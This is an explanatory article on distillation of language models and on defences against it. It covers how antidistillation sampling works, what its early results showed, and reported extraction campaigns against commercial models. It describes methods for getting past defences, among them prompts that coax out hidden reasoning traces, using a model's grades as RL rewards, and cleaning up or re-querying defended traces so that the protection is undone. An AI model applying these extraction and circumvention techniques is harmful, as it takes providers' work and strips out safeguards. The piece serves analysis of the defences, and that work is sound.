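# Antidistillation sampling and hidden reasoning traces as defences against model distillation

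## Distillation and the value of reasoning traces

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that run faster and cost less to serve. An outsider can also distil a model it does not own, by sending it many questions and training a student on the replies. Developers of proprietary models generally forbid this in their terms of use, and several now also try to prevent it by technical means. Much of the effort on both sides concerns the reasoning trace (also called the chain of thought), the step-by-step text that many current models write before their final answer, because it makes unusually good training material.

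### How one model learns from another

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it takes in all the text so far and computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how the probability is spread across tokens. When $\tau$ is near zero, the top-scoring token gets almost all the probability, and at higher values the other tokens become more likely. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. At many steps several tokens would work about equally well, so a provider has some freedom to change the wording without making the answer wrong. Some defences against copying use this freedom.

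Suppose that a teacher, partway through a solution, gives 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "wait". A student whose trainer can see these numbers learns to match the whole distribution, by making the following quantity as small as possible, with $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_S$ for the student's:

$$L_{\text{prob}}=-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

With the text alone, the trainer sees only the sampled token $x$, say "so", and minimises $-\log p_S(x)$. The trainer can't tell from that one example that the teacher might have stopped to reconsider. Averaged over many draws from the teacher, though, this loss equals the cross-entropy computed from the teacher's full distribution. Text alone therefore trains the student in the same direction but with more noise, so the copier needs more examples.

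A company distilling its own model can use the teacher's probabilities or internal activations, while an outsider often has only the model's outputs, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. The quality of the outsider's copy then depends partly on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

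Training a model to reproduce given example texts, token by token, goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The main alternative is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct results. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used. The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and a program scores them. Each attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ then gets an "advantage":

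$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. A worked solution from a stronger teacher avoids this problem, because the student can imitate a solution it would never have found itself.

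### What DeepSeek-R1's students gained

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with openly downloadable weights, in January 2025. Its precursor, R1-Zero, had learned to reason by RL alone, and its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek then generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The fine-tuning made two or three passes over the samples and included no RL.

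To test whether a small model could have reached the same level on its own, the team took the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model it had used for one of the students and trained it for more than 10,000 steps of RL without a teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems that each version solved, averaged over single attempts. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

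| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The student scores higher on every benchmark, by almost 26 points on AIME and by less than 3 on MATH-500, where both models had little room to improve. It also took far less work to train, using 800,000 ready-made samples. Each RL step used 512 attempts, so the model without a teacher generated more than five million attempts of its own during training.

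Smaller students gained less evenly. The one with 1.5 billion parameters beat GPT-4o, then a leading general model from OpenAI, 28.9 to 9.3 on AIME and 83.9 to 74.6 on MATH-500. It lost 33.8 to 49.9 on GPQA Diamond and 16.9 to 32.9 on LiveCodeBench. A tiny model can learn a teacher's approach to contest mathematics without acquiring its scientific knowledge or programming skill.

There are two plausible reasons why the traces matter so much here. The first is that they are long, and in SFT every token provides a training signal. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens in total. The second is that traces include reflection and checking, which Guo and colleagues observe are often missing from solutions written by people. A student needs to see these steps to learn when to go back and try something else.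 However, their experiment compares distillation with RL, not a student that saw the traces with one that saw only the final answers, so it cannot show how much withholding the traces would protect a provider.

### Why providers want to prevent copying

The first reason is money. Anthropic complains in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that competitors can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. DeepSeek's own figures give an idea of the gap. The RL run behind R1-Zero took about 101,000 hours of GPU time, and creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000. Someone with access to a finished teacher can skip the RL run and use roughly as much GPU time as creating the data took. CNAS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that ordinary security does not help, because a copier does not need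 the model weights that American developers have spent heavily on guarding.

The second reason is safety. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain the safeguards that keep the original from helping with, for example, bioweapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument and adds that copiers tend to target skills that require strict safeguards, such as advanced coding. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distillation campaigns can also strip away guardrails meant to keep outputs "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

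Neither Anthropic nor the Forum supports the safety argument with measurements of a distilled model. The mechanism is still credible, because commercial services rely for safety partly on filters outside the model that screen questions and answers, and training a student on copied text does not reproduce those filters. In DeepSeek's own tests with prompts designed to defeat its safety training, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time by itself and 4.3% of the time with the company's separate risk-control system switched on. A copier could build filters and do safety training of its own. The argument is strongest when the copier releases the student's weights to the public, since anyone who downloads them can leave the filters off. People still disagree about whether copying does enough harm to justify preventing it.

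### The evidence that it happens at scale

In February 2026, three American developers went public about distillation within two weeks of each other. OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee in a memo that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through third-party routers that masked where requests came from. It also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation. In a report carried by The News, Reuters said that DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, had not immediately responded. The Taipei Times (2026) took the memo as a sign that OpenAI's attempts to block this traffic had not eliminated the problem.

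Google described attempts to extract the full reasoning of its Gemini models, which users normally see only in summary. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts. The prompts included an instruction that the language of the "thinking content" must match the user's language, apparently to get the model to write out its reasoning in the reply. Google attributed such attempts to "researchers and private sector companies globally" without naming any.

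Anthropic did name names, and gave the most detail. It counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and assigned them to three Chinese companies:

- MiniMax, with over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.
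- Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million, on tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision. In a later phase it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.
- DeepSeek, with over 150,000. Some of its prompts showed Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in another model's RL.

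In the last item, a copier can learn from a teacher's grades without seeing a reasoning trace. Grades are very short outputs, so a defence that protects only long texts does not prevent this.

Anthropic claims "high confidence" in its attribution. It says it relied on IP addresses, request metadata that matched particular researchers and senior staff, shared payment methods and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It published none of the underlying records, and the one prompt it printed is an approximation. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution on trust, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. Three firms independently reported similar behaviour, which makes the general pattern more believable than any single attribution.

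DeepSeek had already answered an earlier form of the accusation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, the company's researchers stated that R1 had not learned by copying examples from other language models. The researchers acknowledge in *DeepSeek-R1* that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have benefited indirectly. They say this was an accident of collecting text from the web. Their denial concerns R1 and does not cover the later traffic that Anthropic describes.

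In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

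One of the agencies' specific charges contains inconsistent dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Both models came out after mid-2025, more than half a year after R1. The agencies may be referring to later updates of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek could not have used either model to train the version of R1 it released in January 2025.

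Volume is also a poor measure of benefit. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI puts R1's entire fine-tuning dataset at 6.4 billion. CNAS concludes that the total, even divided among the three companies, exceeds that dataset "by orders of magnitude". An equal three-way split would be about 8 to 21 times as large, and the actual split was far from equal. If exchanges were of similar length across the companies, DeepSeek's 150,000 would be roughly 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset, while MiniMax's share would be at least 19 times that dataset. On these numbers, Anthropic's disclosure is much more serious for MiniMax than for DeepSeek.

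It is even harder to know how much the copiers gained. CNAS explains that a clean measurement would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and nobody outside the companies has the model or the data. CNAS instead infers a benefit from the companies' behaviour, since well-funded firms in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to go to this much trouble for nothing. That inference seems reasonable, but it doesn't show how much distillation helps, or therefore how much of that benefit a successful defence would remove.

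### Three kinds of measure and how to judge them

A provider can try to prevent distillation in three ways. It can change the output so that the text is still useful to readers but less useful for training a student model. It can hide the reasoning and show the user a summary or only the answer. Or it can limit access by checking who its customers are, capping how much they can ask, or treating suspected copiers differently. The September advisory recommends combining the first and third approaches by detecting suspicious accounts and then subtly altering the responses they get. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

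Each measure has an effect on the student and an effect on the service. For the student, the useful comparison involves three scores: the undistilled baseline $S_0$, which the student gets before any training on the teacher's outputs; $S_1$, after training on ordinary outputs; and $S_d$, after training on defended ones. The share of the gain that the defence removes is then

$$\frac{S_1-S_d}{S_1-S_0}$$

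Suppose a student model scores 30% before distillation and would reach 70% if trained on ordinary outputs, but reaches 60% when trained on defended ones. The defence lowers the final score by ten points, but the copier still gets three quarters of the improvement it would have had from ordinary outputs. The result also depends on what the copier does with the outputs, since one that filters them or queries the model again may recover much of the loss.

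The harm to the service takes more forms and cannot be captured by one number. Answers may become less accurate or harder to follow, replies may arrive more slowly, and customers who want to check a model's reasoning may be unable to. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, said that AI companies face a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping their products easy to use. Anthropic has said that it wants safeguards that weaken its outputs as training material "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Aiming a defence only at suspected copiers may help, but the Frontier Model Forum concedes that every extraction method it describes also has innocent uses, and a customer flagged by mistake would pay for worse answers without knowing it.

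## Antidistillation sampling: how it works and what it first achieved

Antidistillation sampling (ADS) changes a model's text as the model writes it. Before each token, ADS estimates how much every possible next token would harm a student model trained on it, and makes the harmful ones somewhat more likely. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in April 2025 and appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who propose other defences of this kind usually compare them with ADS.

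Part of the motive was to keep reasoning traces visible. If the traces taught badly, a provider would have less reason to hide them.

### Two aims

Savani and colleagues set two conditions for the altered outputs. Students trained on them should do worse on a chosen task than students trained on the teacher's ordinary outputs, and the altered tokens should remain probable under the teacher's ordinary distribution, so that the teacher still performs well.

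Both conditions are weaker than they may sound. The first requires only that the student's score on defended outputs, $S_d$, be lower than its score on ordinary ones, $S_1$, while a provider would like $S_d$ to be no higher than the undistilled baseline, $S_0$. The second concerns the probability of tokens, which doesn't guarantee that the text is readable. A token with a 5% chance is far from impossible, but a reader may find a text with many such tokens very strange.

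### Measuring the harm done by one token

The defender doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy student, as a stand-in. The proxy has weights $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss $\ell(\theta)$ on the task that the defender wants to protect. The loss is the negative log-probability that the proxy gives to a set of reference texts, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. A lower loss means that the proxy predicts those texts better.

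Suppose that the teacher has written the text $c$ and is about to choose the next token. For any candidate $v$, the defender can ask what would happen if the proxy took one training step on it. Supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction that makes $v$ more probable:

$$\theta'=\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(v\mid c)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The penalty for $v$ is the resulting change in the loss:

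$$\Delta(v\mid c)=\ell(\theta')-\ell(\theta)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, training on $v$ makes the proxy worse at the task. If it is negative, $v$ is good training material. ADS adds the penalty, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to the teacher's log-probabilities and samples from the result:

$$\tilde p(v\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(v\mid c)}{\tau}+\lambda\,\Delta(v\mid c)\right)$$

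The number $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The word "penalty" is slightly confusing, because the penalty is on the copier and a high penalty makes a token more likely.

### From a gradient per token to two forward passes

This formula is impractical to compute directly. The Qwen models in the experiments choose each token from about 150,000 candidates. For every candidate, the defender would have to compute a gradient, update a copy of the proxy and measure that copy's loss on the whole task dataset. The defender would have to repeat this for each token generated, so a trace of 1,000 tokens would take about 150 million such rounds.

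The derivation removes this cost in two stages. The first uses the fact that a very small step changes the loss in proportion to the size of the step. Dividing the penalty by $\eta$ and letting $\eta$ shrink towards zero gives

$$\lim_{\eta\to0}\frac{\Delta(v\mid c)}{\eta}=\big\langle \nabla\ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(v\mid c)\big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The first list gives the direction in which the proxy gets worse at the task fastest, and the second gives the direction in which training on $v$ would push it. The inner product is positive when the two directions broadly agree, which is when training on $v$ makes the proxy worse. Dividing by $\eta$ rescales every token's penalty by the same factor, so the defender can absorb that factor into $\lambda$.

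The loss gradient, $g=\nabla\ell(\theta)$, no longer depends on the token, so the defender can compute it once, over a dataset of any size, and store it. But the second gradient still differs from token to token. Computing it directly would take one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, as Savani and colleagues point out in their conference slides.

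The second stage uses the same inner product, which so far has described how fast the loss changes when the weights move in the direction of $v$'s gradient. Since the order of the two lists makes no difference, it also describes how fast $\log p_\theta(v\mid c)$ changes when the weights move in the direction $g$. That rate is easy to estimate by moving the weights slightly along $g$ and, separately, slightly in the opposite direction, then comparing the two values of $\log p_\theta(v\mid c)$.

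$$\widehat\Delta(v\mid c)=\frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(v\mid c)-\log p_{\theta-\epsilon g}(v\mid c)}{2\epsilon}$$

A forward pass, the computation a model performs to predict the next token, produces probabilities for the entire vocabulary at once. Two forward passes, one through each shifted copy of the proxy, therefore give the penalties for all 150,000 tokens.

The copy at $\theta+\epsilon g$ is slightly worse at the task than the original proxy, and the copy at $\theta-\epsilon g$ is slightly better. A token gets a high penalty if the worse copy gives it more probability than the better copy does. ADS makes the teacher more likely to choose tokens with a high penalty.

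The method originally compared one shifted copy of the proxy with the unshifted proxy and divided the difference by $\epsilon$. Savani and colleagues later switched to the two-sided version, although the algorithm summary box in their revised paper still shows the old formula. Both versions need two forward passes, but the two-sided estimate is usually more accurate because its error shrinks with $\epsilon^2$ rather than $\epsilon$.

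### The algorithm and its settings

The complete procedure is short:

1. Compute $g$ once on the task dataset, and store the two copies of the proxy at $\theta+\epsilon g$ and $\theta-\epsilon g$.
2. Run the teacher on the text so far to get its log-probabilities.
3. Run both copies of the proxy on the same text, subtract their log-probabilities and divide by $2\epsilon$.
4. Divide the teacher's log-probabilities by $\tau$, add $\lambda$ times the penalties, convert the sums to probabilities and draw a token.
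5. Add the token to the text and return to step 2 until the answer is complete.

The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the provider distorts its own output. At zero, ADS is ordinary sampling. Values of $\lambda$ are hard to compare across setups, because the penalties grow or shrink with the size of the loss gradient. Savani and colleagues print sample traces with $\lambda$ between about 0.002 and 0.007, whereas *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same team's published code with low, medium and high settings of 0.0316, 0.05 and 0.18.

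The shift $\epsilon$ affects only the accuracy of the estimate. The straight-line approximation becomes inaccurate if the shift is too large, but if it is too small, the two copies are almost identical and rounding errors outweigh the difference between them, especially in the 16-bit number format that language models commonly use. Savani and colleagues compared the estimates with exactly computed penalties, chose 0.01, and advised other users to repeat the check on their own proxy.

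The temperature sets how much weight the teacher's log-probabilities have relative to the penalties. At a low temperature, dividing by $\tau$ magnifies the gaps between the log-probabilities, so the same $\lambda$ has less effect on which token is sampled.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, the teacher gives 60% to "so", 30% to "therefore" and 10% to "wait". Suppose, for illustration, that the two proxy copies yield penalties of −2, +1 and +4 respectively, so that "so" would help a student and "wait" would harm it the most. At temperature 1, each token's new weight is its old probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$.

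With $\lambda=0.1$, the weights are

$$0.6\,e^{-0.2}\approx0.491,\qquad 0.3\,e^{0.1}\approx0.332,\qquad 0.1\,e^{0.4}\approx0.149$$

They add up to about 0.972, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities in the second row of the table. The third row shows the result of the same calculation with $\lambda=0.5$.

| | "so" (−2) | "therefore" (+1) | "wait" (+4) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
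| Ordinary sampling | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| ADS, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 | +2.07 |

The last column shows the expected effect on the student of one training step on the token that the teacher draws. With ordinary sampling, the step helps the student a little. With the weaker setting, the average step does almost nothing, even though the teacher's most likely token stays the same. With the stronger setting, the average step harms the student, but the teacher now draws "wait", originally its least likely token, half the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 while keeping $\lambda=0.5$ would reduce the probability of "wait" to about 21%.

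Whether ADS is useful depends on how often a real teacher has several possible next tokens that are about equally good for the reader but differ in how much they help the student. If the tokens that most harm the student are mostly ones to which the teacher assigns low probability, the provider can protect its model only by making its output worse.

### The first experiments

Savani and colleagues used three different models, so that the defender would not have an exact copy of the student. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the six students that DeepSeek made from R1. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The main benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The team also reported results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They set aside 30% of each original training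 set to compute the proxy's loss gradient.

A defender can always lower a student's accuracy by making the teacher worse, so the researchers compared ADS with simply raising the temperature $\tau$. As $\tau$ goes up, the teacher's accuracy falls and its traces eventually become poor training data. For each method, the researchers plotted the student's accuracy against the teacher's. If ADS only added noise, its curve would match the one for temperature.

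On GSM8K, ADS pushed the student below its undistilled baseline while the teacher still solved about 70% of the problems. With temperature alone, the teacher's accuracy had to fall to about 20% to achieve the same result. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, a talk given soon after the paper's release, its senior author Kolter (2025) noted that a teacher still produced useful training data when noise had reduced its accuracy to 50%.

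The teacher solves about 90% of GSM8K without a defence, so its accuracy fell by about 20 points in the headline result. No company would accept that loss for its paying customers, so the milder settings are more relevant. When the teacher dropped only from 90% to 89%, the student fell from 65% to 56%. According to Kolter, when the teacher was at 80%, the student fell from 62% to about 45%.

The conference slides of Savani and colleagues show an example in which ordinary traces improve the student by 30 points and ADS traces lower it by 6. If a 30-point gain is typical of GSM8K, the figures above imply that the defence removes roughly 30% of the student's gain when the teacher loses one point, and a little under 60% when the teacher loses ten. The one-point result is surprisingly good for such a small loss, but the copier still keeps most of the gain.

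Results vary between benchmarks. On MMLU, the undefended teacher scored 72% and its student up to 52%. When each method lowered the teacher's accuracy by four points, the student scored 40% with ADS but still about 52% with a higher temperature. According to the slides, a five-point drop in teacher accuracy lowered the student's accuracy by roughly 10, 20 and 3 points on the three benchmarks. The 3-point loss was apparently on MATH, which is hard for a student this small. In a later run in *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the same student reached only 15% on MATH even with ordinary traces, so a defence had little accuracy to reduce.

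Results also vary between laboratories. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used the same teacher and student on GSM8K. The student reached 50.4% when ADS held the teacher at 78.9%, whereas Allouah and colleagues got 34% with the teacher at 82%. Both groups confirm that ADS harms a student that trains on everything it collects. But the size of the effect depends on details of training, so a provider couldn't use the original curves to predict how much protection it would get.

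### Is it more than noise?

To check whether ADS works only because it disturbs the teacher in a peculiar way, Savani and colleagues shuffled the proxy's penalties randomly among the tokens and flipped some of their signs. This kept the disturbances the same size but removed the information about which tokens harm a student. If the penalties were just noise, shuffling them would make no difference. In the slides, the team concludes from the comparison that the original penalties carry important information about individual tokens.

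The training curves support this. As the Llama student trained on ADS traces, its loss on the traces fell as usual while its loss on the protected task rose, so learning the traces made it worse at mathematics. The derivation predicts this effect for a single step of the proxy, but here it occurred over a whole training run in a model from a different family.

### What a perturbed trace looks like

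Savani and colleagues print traces at three levels of damage. In the mildest, where the teacher scores 82%, the trace solves a problem about Betty, who has $95 and is saving for a $100 wallet. Most of the reasoning reads like any other model's. Near the end the teacher writes "1000 minus 95", immediately corrects it to 100 minus 95, and then refers to "Stingy Betty". The word "beverage" also appears for no reason. The answer is correct, and a user would probably accept it.

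At 71%, near the headline result, the reasoning is obviously damaged. The problem is to work out how much a painter earns from his pictures. In its reasoning section, the teacher repeats the word "fiber" over and over, then apologises for being unable to help with "painting charges" because its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests (a way for programs to call one another over a network). After that section, it writes out a clean, correct solution with the answer $1,200.

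By contrast, the example for a higher temperature at almost the same accuracy has fluent reasoning. The teacher swaps the numbers of large and small paintings and gets $960, but the written solution then reaches the right total. Two teachers with equal scores can therefore be bad in different ways. A customer, or a copier who wants to throw out bad examples, can easily spot a page of "fiber" but will have trouble spotting an error in fluent prose.

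At 28%, the reasoning trace is mostly fragments of English and Chinese, with recognisable steps of the calculation scattered among them. The teacher still answers that question correctly.

This is possible partly because of how the experiments measure accuracy. After each trace, the researchers add text that begins a final answer and let the teacher write up to 32 more tokens, so the teacher can still be marked correct after an incoherent trace. This is a reasonable way to compare models, but it means that "teacher accuracy" measures whether the model can still produce the right answer, and a customer who received the same reply might well consider it broken.

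Later measurements suggest that the odd traces aren't rare. Allouah and colleagues had a language model grade traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step, and ADS produced fewer high-scoring traces than the undefended teacher on both GSM8K and MATH. Dao and colleagues found that fluency drops more sharply as $\lambda$ rises. They also checked 50 ADS traces by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, and judged the reasoning strictly valid in 31. They did not check ordinary traces this way, so some of the other 19 failures may come from the teacher rather than from ADS.

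This is a drawback for a method meant to let providers keep their reasoning visible. Much of the damage is to the reasoning itself, which a provider could otherwise hide without changing the final answer.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that ADS also lowers the teacher's scores outside mathematics, on general-knowledge benchmarks.

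### Running cost

Antidistillation sampling nearly doubles the arithmetic of ordinary sampling, because each token requires two passes through a proxy with three billion weights as well as one through the teacher, which has seven billion. Savani and colleagues describe the extra computation as minimal, which is fair in comparison with 150,000 backward passes per token.

Dao and colleagues measured the cost on a single H100, a high-end graphics processor, with 64 traces at a time and a limit of 1,024 tokens per trace:

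| | Time per batch | Tokens per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher | 25.8 s | 828.5 | 20.1 GB |
| ADS | 89.2 s | 465.1 | 39.3 GB |

A batch takes about 3.5 times as long with ADS, but generation speed per token falls only by a factor of 1.8, close to the predicted slowdown. The rest of the delay must come from longer traces. Multiplying time by speed gives about 21,000 tokens per batch for the ordinary teacher and 41,000 for ADS, almost twice as many. Some traces probably ramble or repeat a word until they hit the limit. Providers usually charge by the token, so customers could end up paying for the extra length.

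Allouah and colleagues found similar delays, with antidistillation sampling taking 2.9 times as long as ordinary generation on GSM8K and 3.9 times as long on MATH. Their simpler defence, Product-of-Experts, needs only one proxy pass per token and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation on GSM8K and 2.3 times as long on MATH.

The relative overhead would be smaller for a large commercial model, since two passes through a three-billion-weight proxy add little computation to that of a teacher many times its size. The slides also show ADS working with a proxy of 1.5 billion weights, but a smaller proxy may resemble the copier's model less.

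### The proxy and the real student

The derivation concerns only the proxy, so the provider has to assume that a token that harms the proxy will also harm a student it has never seen. Savani and colleagues state this assumption in their slides. Their evidence for it is encouraging but limited. Penalties from a Qwen proxy harmed a Llama student, and the results were broadly similar when the teacher and student came from the same family.

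But the student in the main experiment had three billion weights, the same number as the proxy. The largest model DeepSeek distilled from R1 had 70 billion, and the companies that American developers accuse of copying their models train even larger ones. A token that confuses a small model may not harm one that already reasons well.

The defender in these experiments also knew which skill the student would try to learn. The loss gradient for GSM8K came from GSM8K's training set, and the test used more problems of the same kind. Savani and colleagues note that the loss can cover any ability the provider wants to protect. A company selling a general model would need it to cover mathematics, programming, law and everything else its customers ask about. A single gradient averaged over all of these might protect each of them less well, but the paper doesn't test this.

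The penalty is also approximate because it accounts for only one infinitesimal step from the proxy's starting weights, while a real student takes thousands of steps and moves steadily away from its starting point. The training curves suggest that this matters less than one might expect, at least for a student that trains on every trace as given.

A copier need not trust the output of ADS. Savani and colleagues compare ADS to a stream cipher, because the disturbance changes with every token and depends on a proxy that outsiders can't see. The comparison overstates the protection, since a copier with a similar small model and similar problems could estimate much the same penalties. Kolter was more cautious in his talk, calling ADS "not a practical approach yet" and saying he was sure that people could circumvent it with filters.

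## Antidistillation sampling against students that adapt

Savani and colleagues criticised earlier defences that distort a model's probabilities in a fixed way, because a copier who stores enough inputs and outputs can learn to reverse the distortion. But their experiments used a passive student, which trains on every trace as received. An adaptive student might clean up the traces first, ask the teacher again when an answer is wrong, or give some traces more weight than others. When other research groups tested adaptive students in 2026, ADS lost much of its effect.

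### What the copier can do

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that a defence can't be judged without first specifying what the copier can do. They describe a copier by its query budget $Q$, the total number of calls it can make to the teacher; its data budget $D$, the number of distinct prompts it has; and its interface profile. The interface profile covers what a user can send besides the prompt, what the provider does to a reply before releasing it, and what comes back besides text, such as token probabilities.

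Earlier evaluations sent each prompt once, so $Q$ equalled $D$. A real copier has no reason to send each prompt only once, because good problems are hard to collect and repeating one takes only another call. Libon and colleagues set no limit on what copiers do on their own computers, since a provider can't limit it.

They repeated the original GSM8K experiment with the same teacher, proxy and student, using 5,231 prompts. They focused on five strengths of antidistillation sampling at which the teacher still solved at least 70% of the problems, compared with about 90% without a defence.

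### Deleting the repetition

The first improvement needs no extra queries. ADS traces often get stuck repeating a word or symbol, so Libon and colleagues wrote a simple clean-up procedure that goes over each trace three times. It reduces any run of five or more identical characters to one, deletes consecutive identical lines and collapses repeated phrases of up to six tokens. In one example, the teacher correctly works out how many minutes a day a man spends on his dog, then writes "xD" on line after line. The procedure deletes the "xD" lines and leaves the solution intact.

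The clean-up had a large effect. A student trained on the raw traces did worse than the undistilled baseline at the stronger settings, but a student trained on the cleaned traces beat the baseline at all five settings.

Measurements in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) help explain why such a crude step works. Across 2,470 MATH problems, 41% of the tokens in ADS traces were repetition, compared with almost none in ordinary traces. About 88% of the ADS traces hit the 2,048-token limit before finishing, compared with 51% of the ordinary ones. Much of the damage was therefore filler, which a copier can remove without understanding the mathematics.

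Libon and colleagues also tried more careful cleaning. They had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, mark tokens that looked like noise for deletion. It could only delete tokens, so it couldn't add its own knowledge to the traces. With this cleaning and the removal of repetition, the student lost about one point of accuracy for each point the teacher lost. ADS is meant to reduce the student's accuracy much more than the teacher's, so this result removes its main advantage. Asking the student model to rephrase the traces worked about as well at the milder settings. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly.

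### Asking the teacher again

With the query budget still at 5,231, asking again after a wrong answer made little difference, because every extra attempt at one problem meant skipping another. Larger budgets helped. At the three mildest settings, a copier with twice as many queries as prompts got a student almost as good as if the teacher had used a higher temperature instead of ADS. A higher temperature barely harms the student in this range, so ADS had very little effect. At the two stronger settings, doubling the budget did not recover nearly all of the student's lost performance.

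To decide how many queries an evaluation should allow, Libon and colleagues look at what the defence does to honest users. ADS makes the teacher wrong more often, so a user who needs a correct answer has to retry. Their "matched-utility budget" gives the copier as many tries per prompt as that user would need on average. If the defended teacher is right 70% of the time and attempts are independent, the average is

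$$\frac{1}{0.7}\approx1.43$$

A copier with 5,231 prompts would then get about 7,500 calls. A stronger defence makes honest users retry more, so the copier should be allowed more calls.

The true average is higher, because failures cluster on hard problems. Suppose the teacher solves half the problems 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of tries rises to 1.56. If attempts were independent, a teacher with 70% accuracy would solve almost every problem within 16 tries, but the real one left up to a tenth of them unsolved. Libon and colleagues excluded those problems from their average, so they underestimate the budget.

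Even so, the matched-utility budget brought the student close to full recovery at the stronger settings too. This curve is an estimate interpolated between the tested budgets, so it is less certain than the other results.

The argument also assumes that an honest user notices when an answer is wrong. A copier working through GSM8K has the answer key, but a customer with a real question often doesn't and may accept the mistake, which is worse for them than having to retry. For the same reason, retrying helps copiers most on problems with answers they can check.

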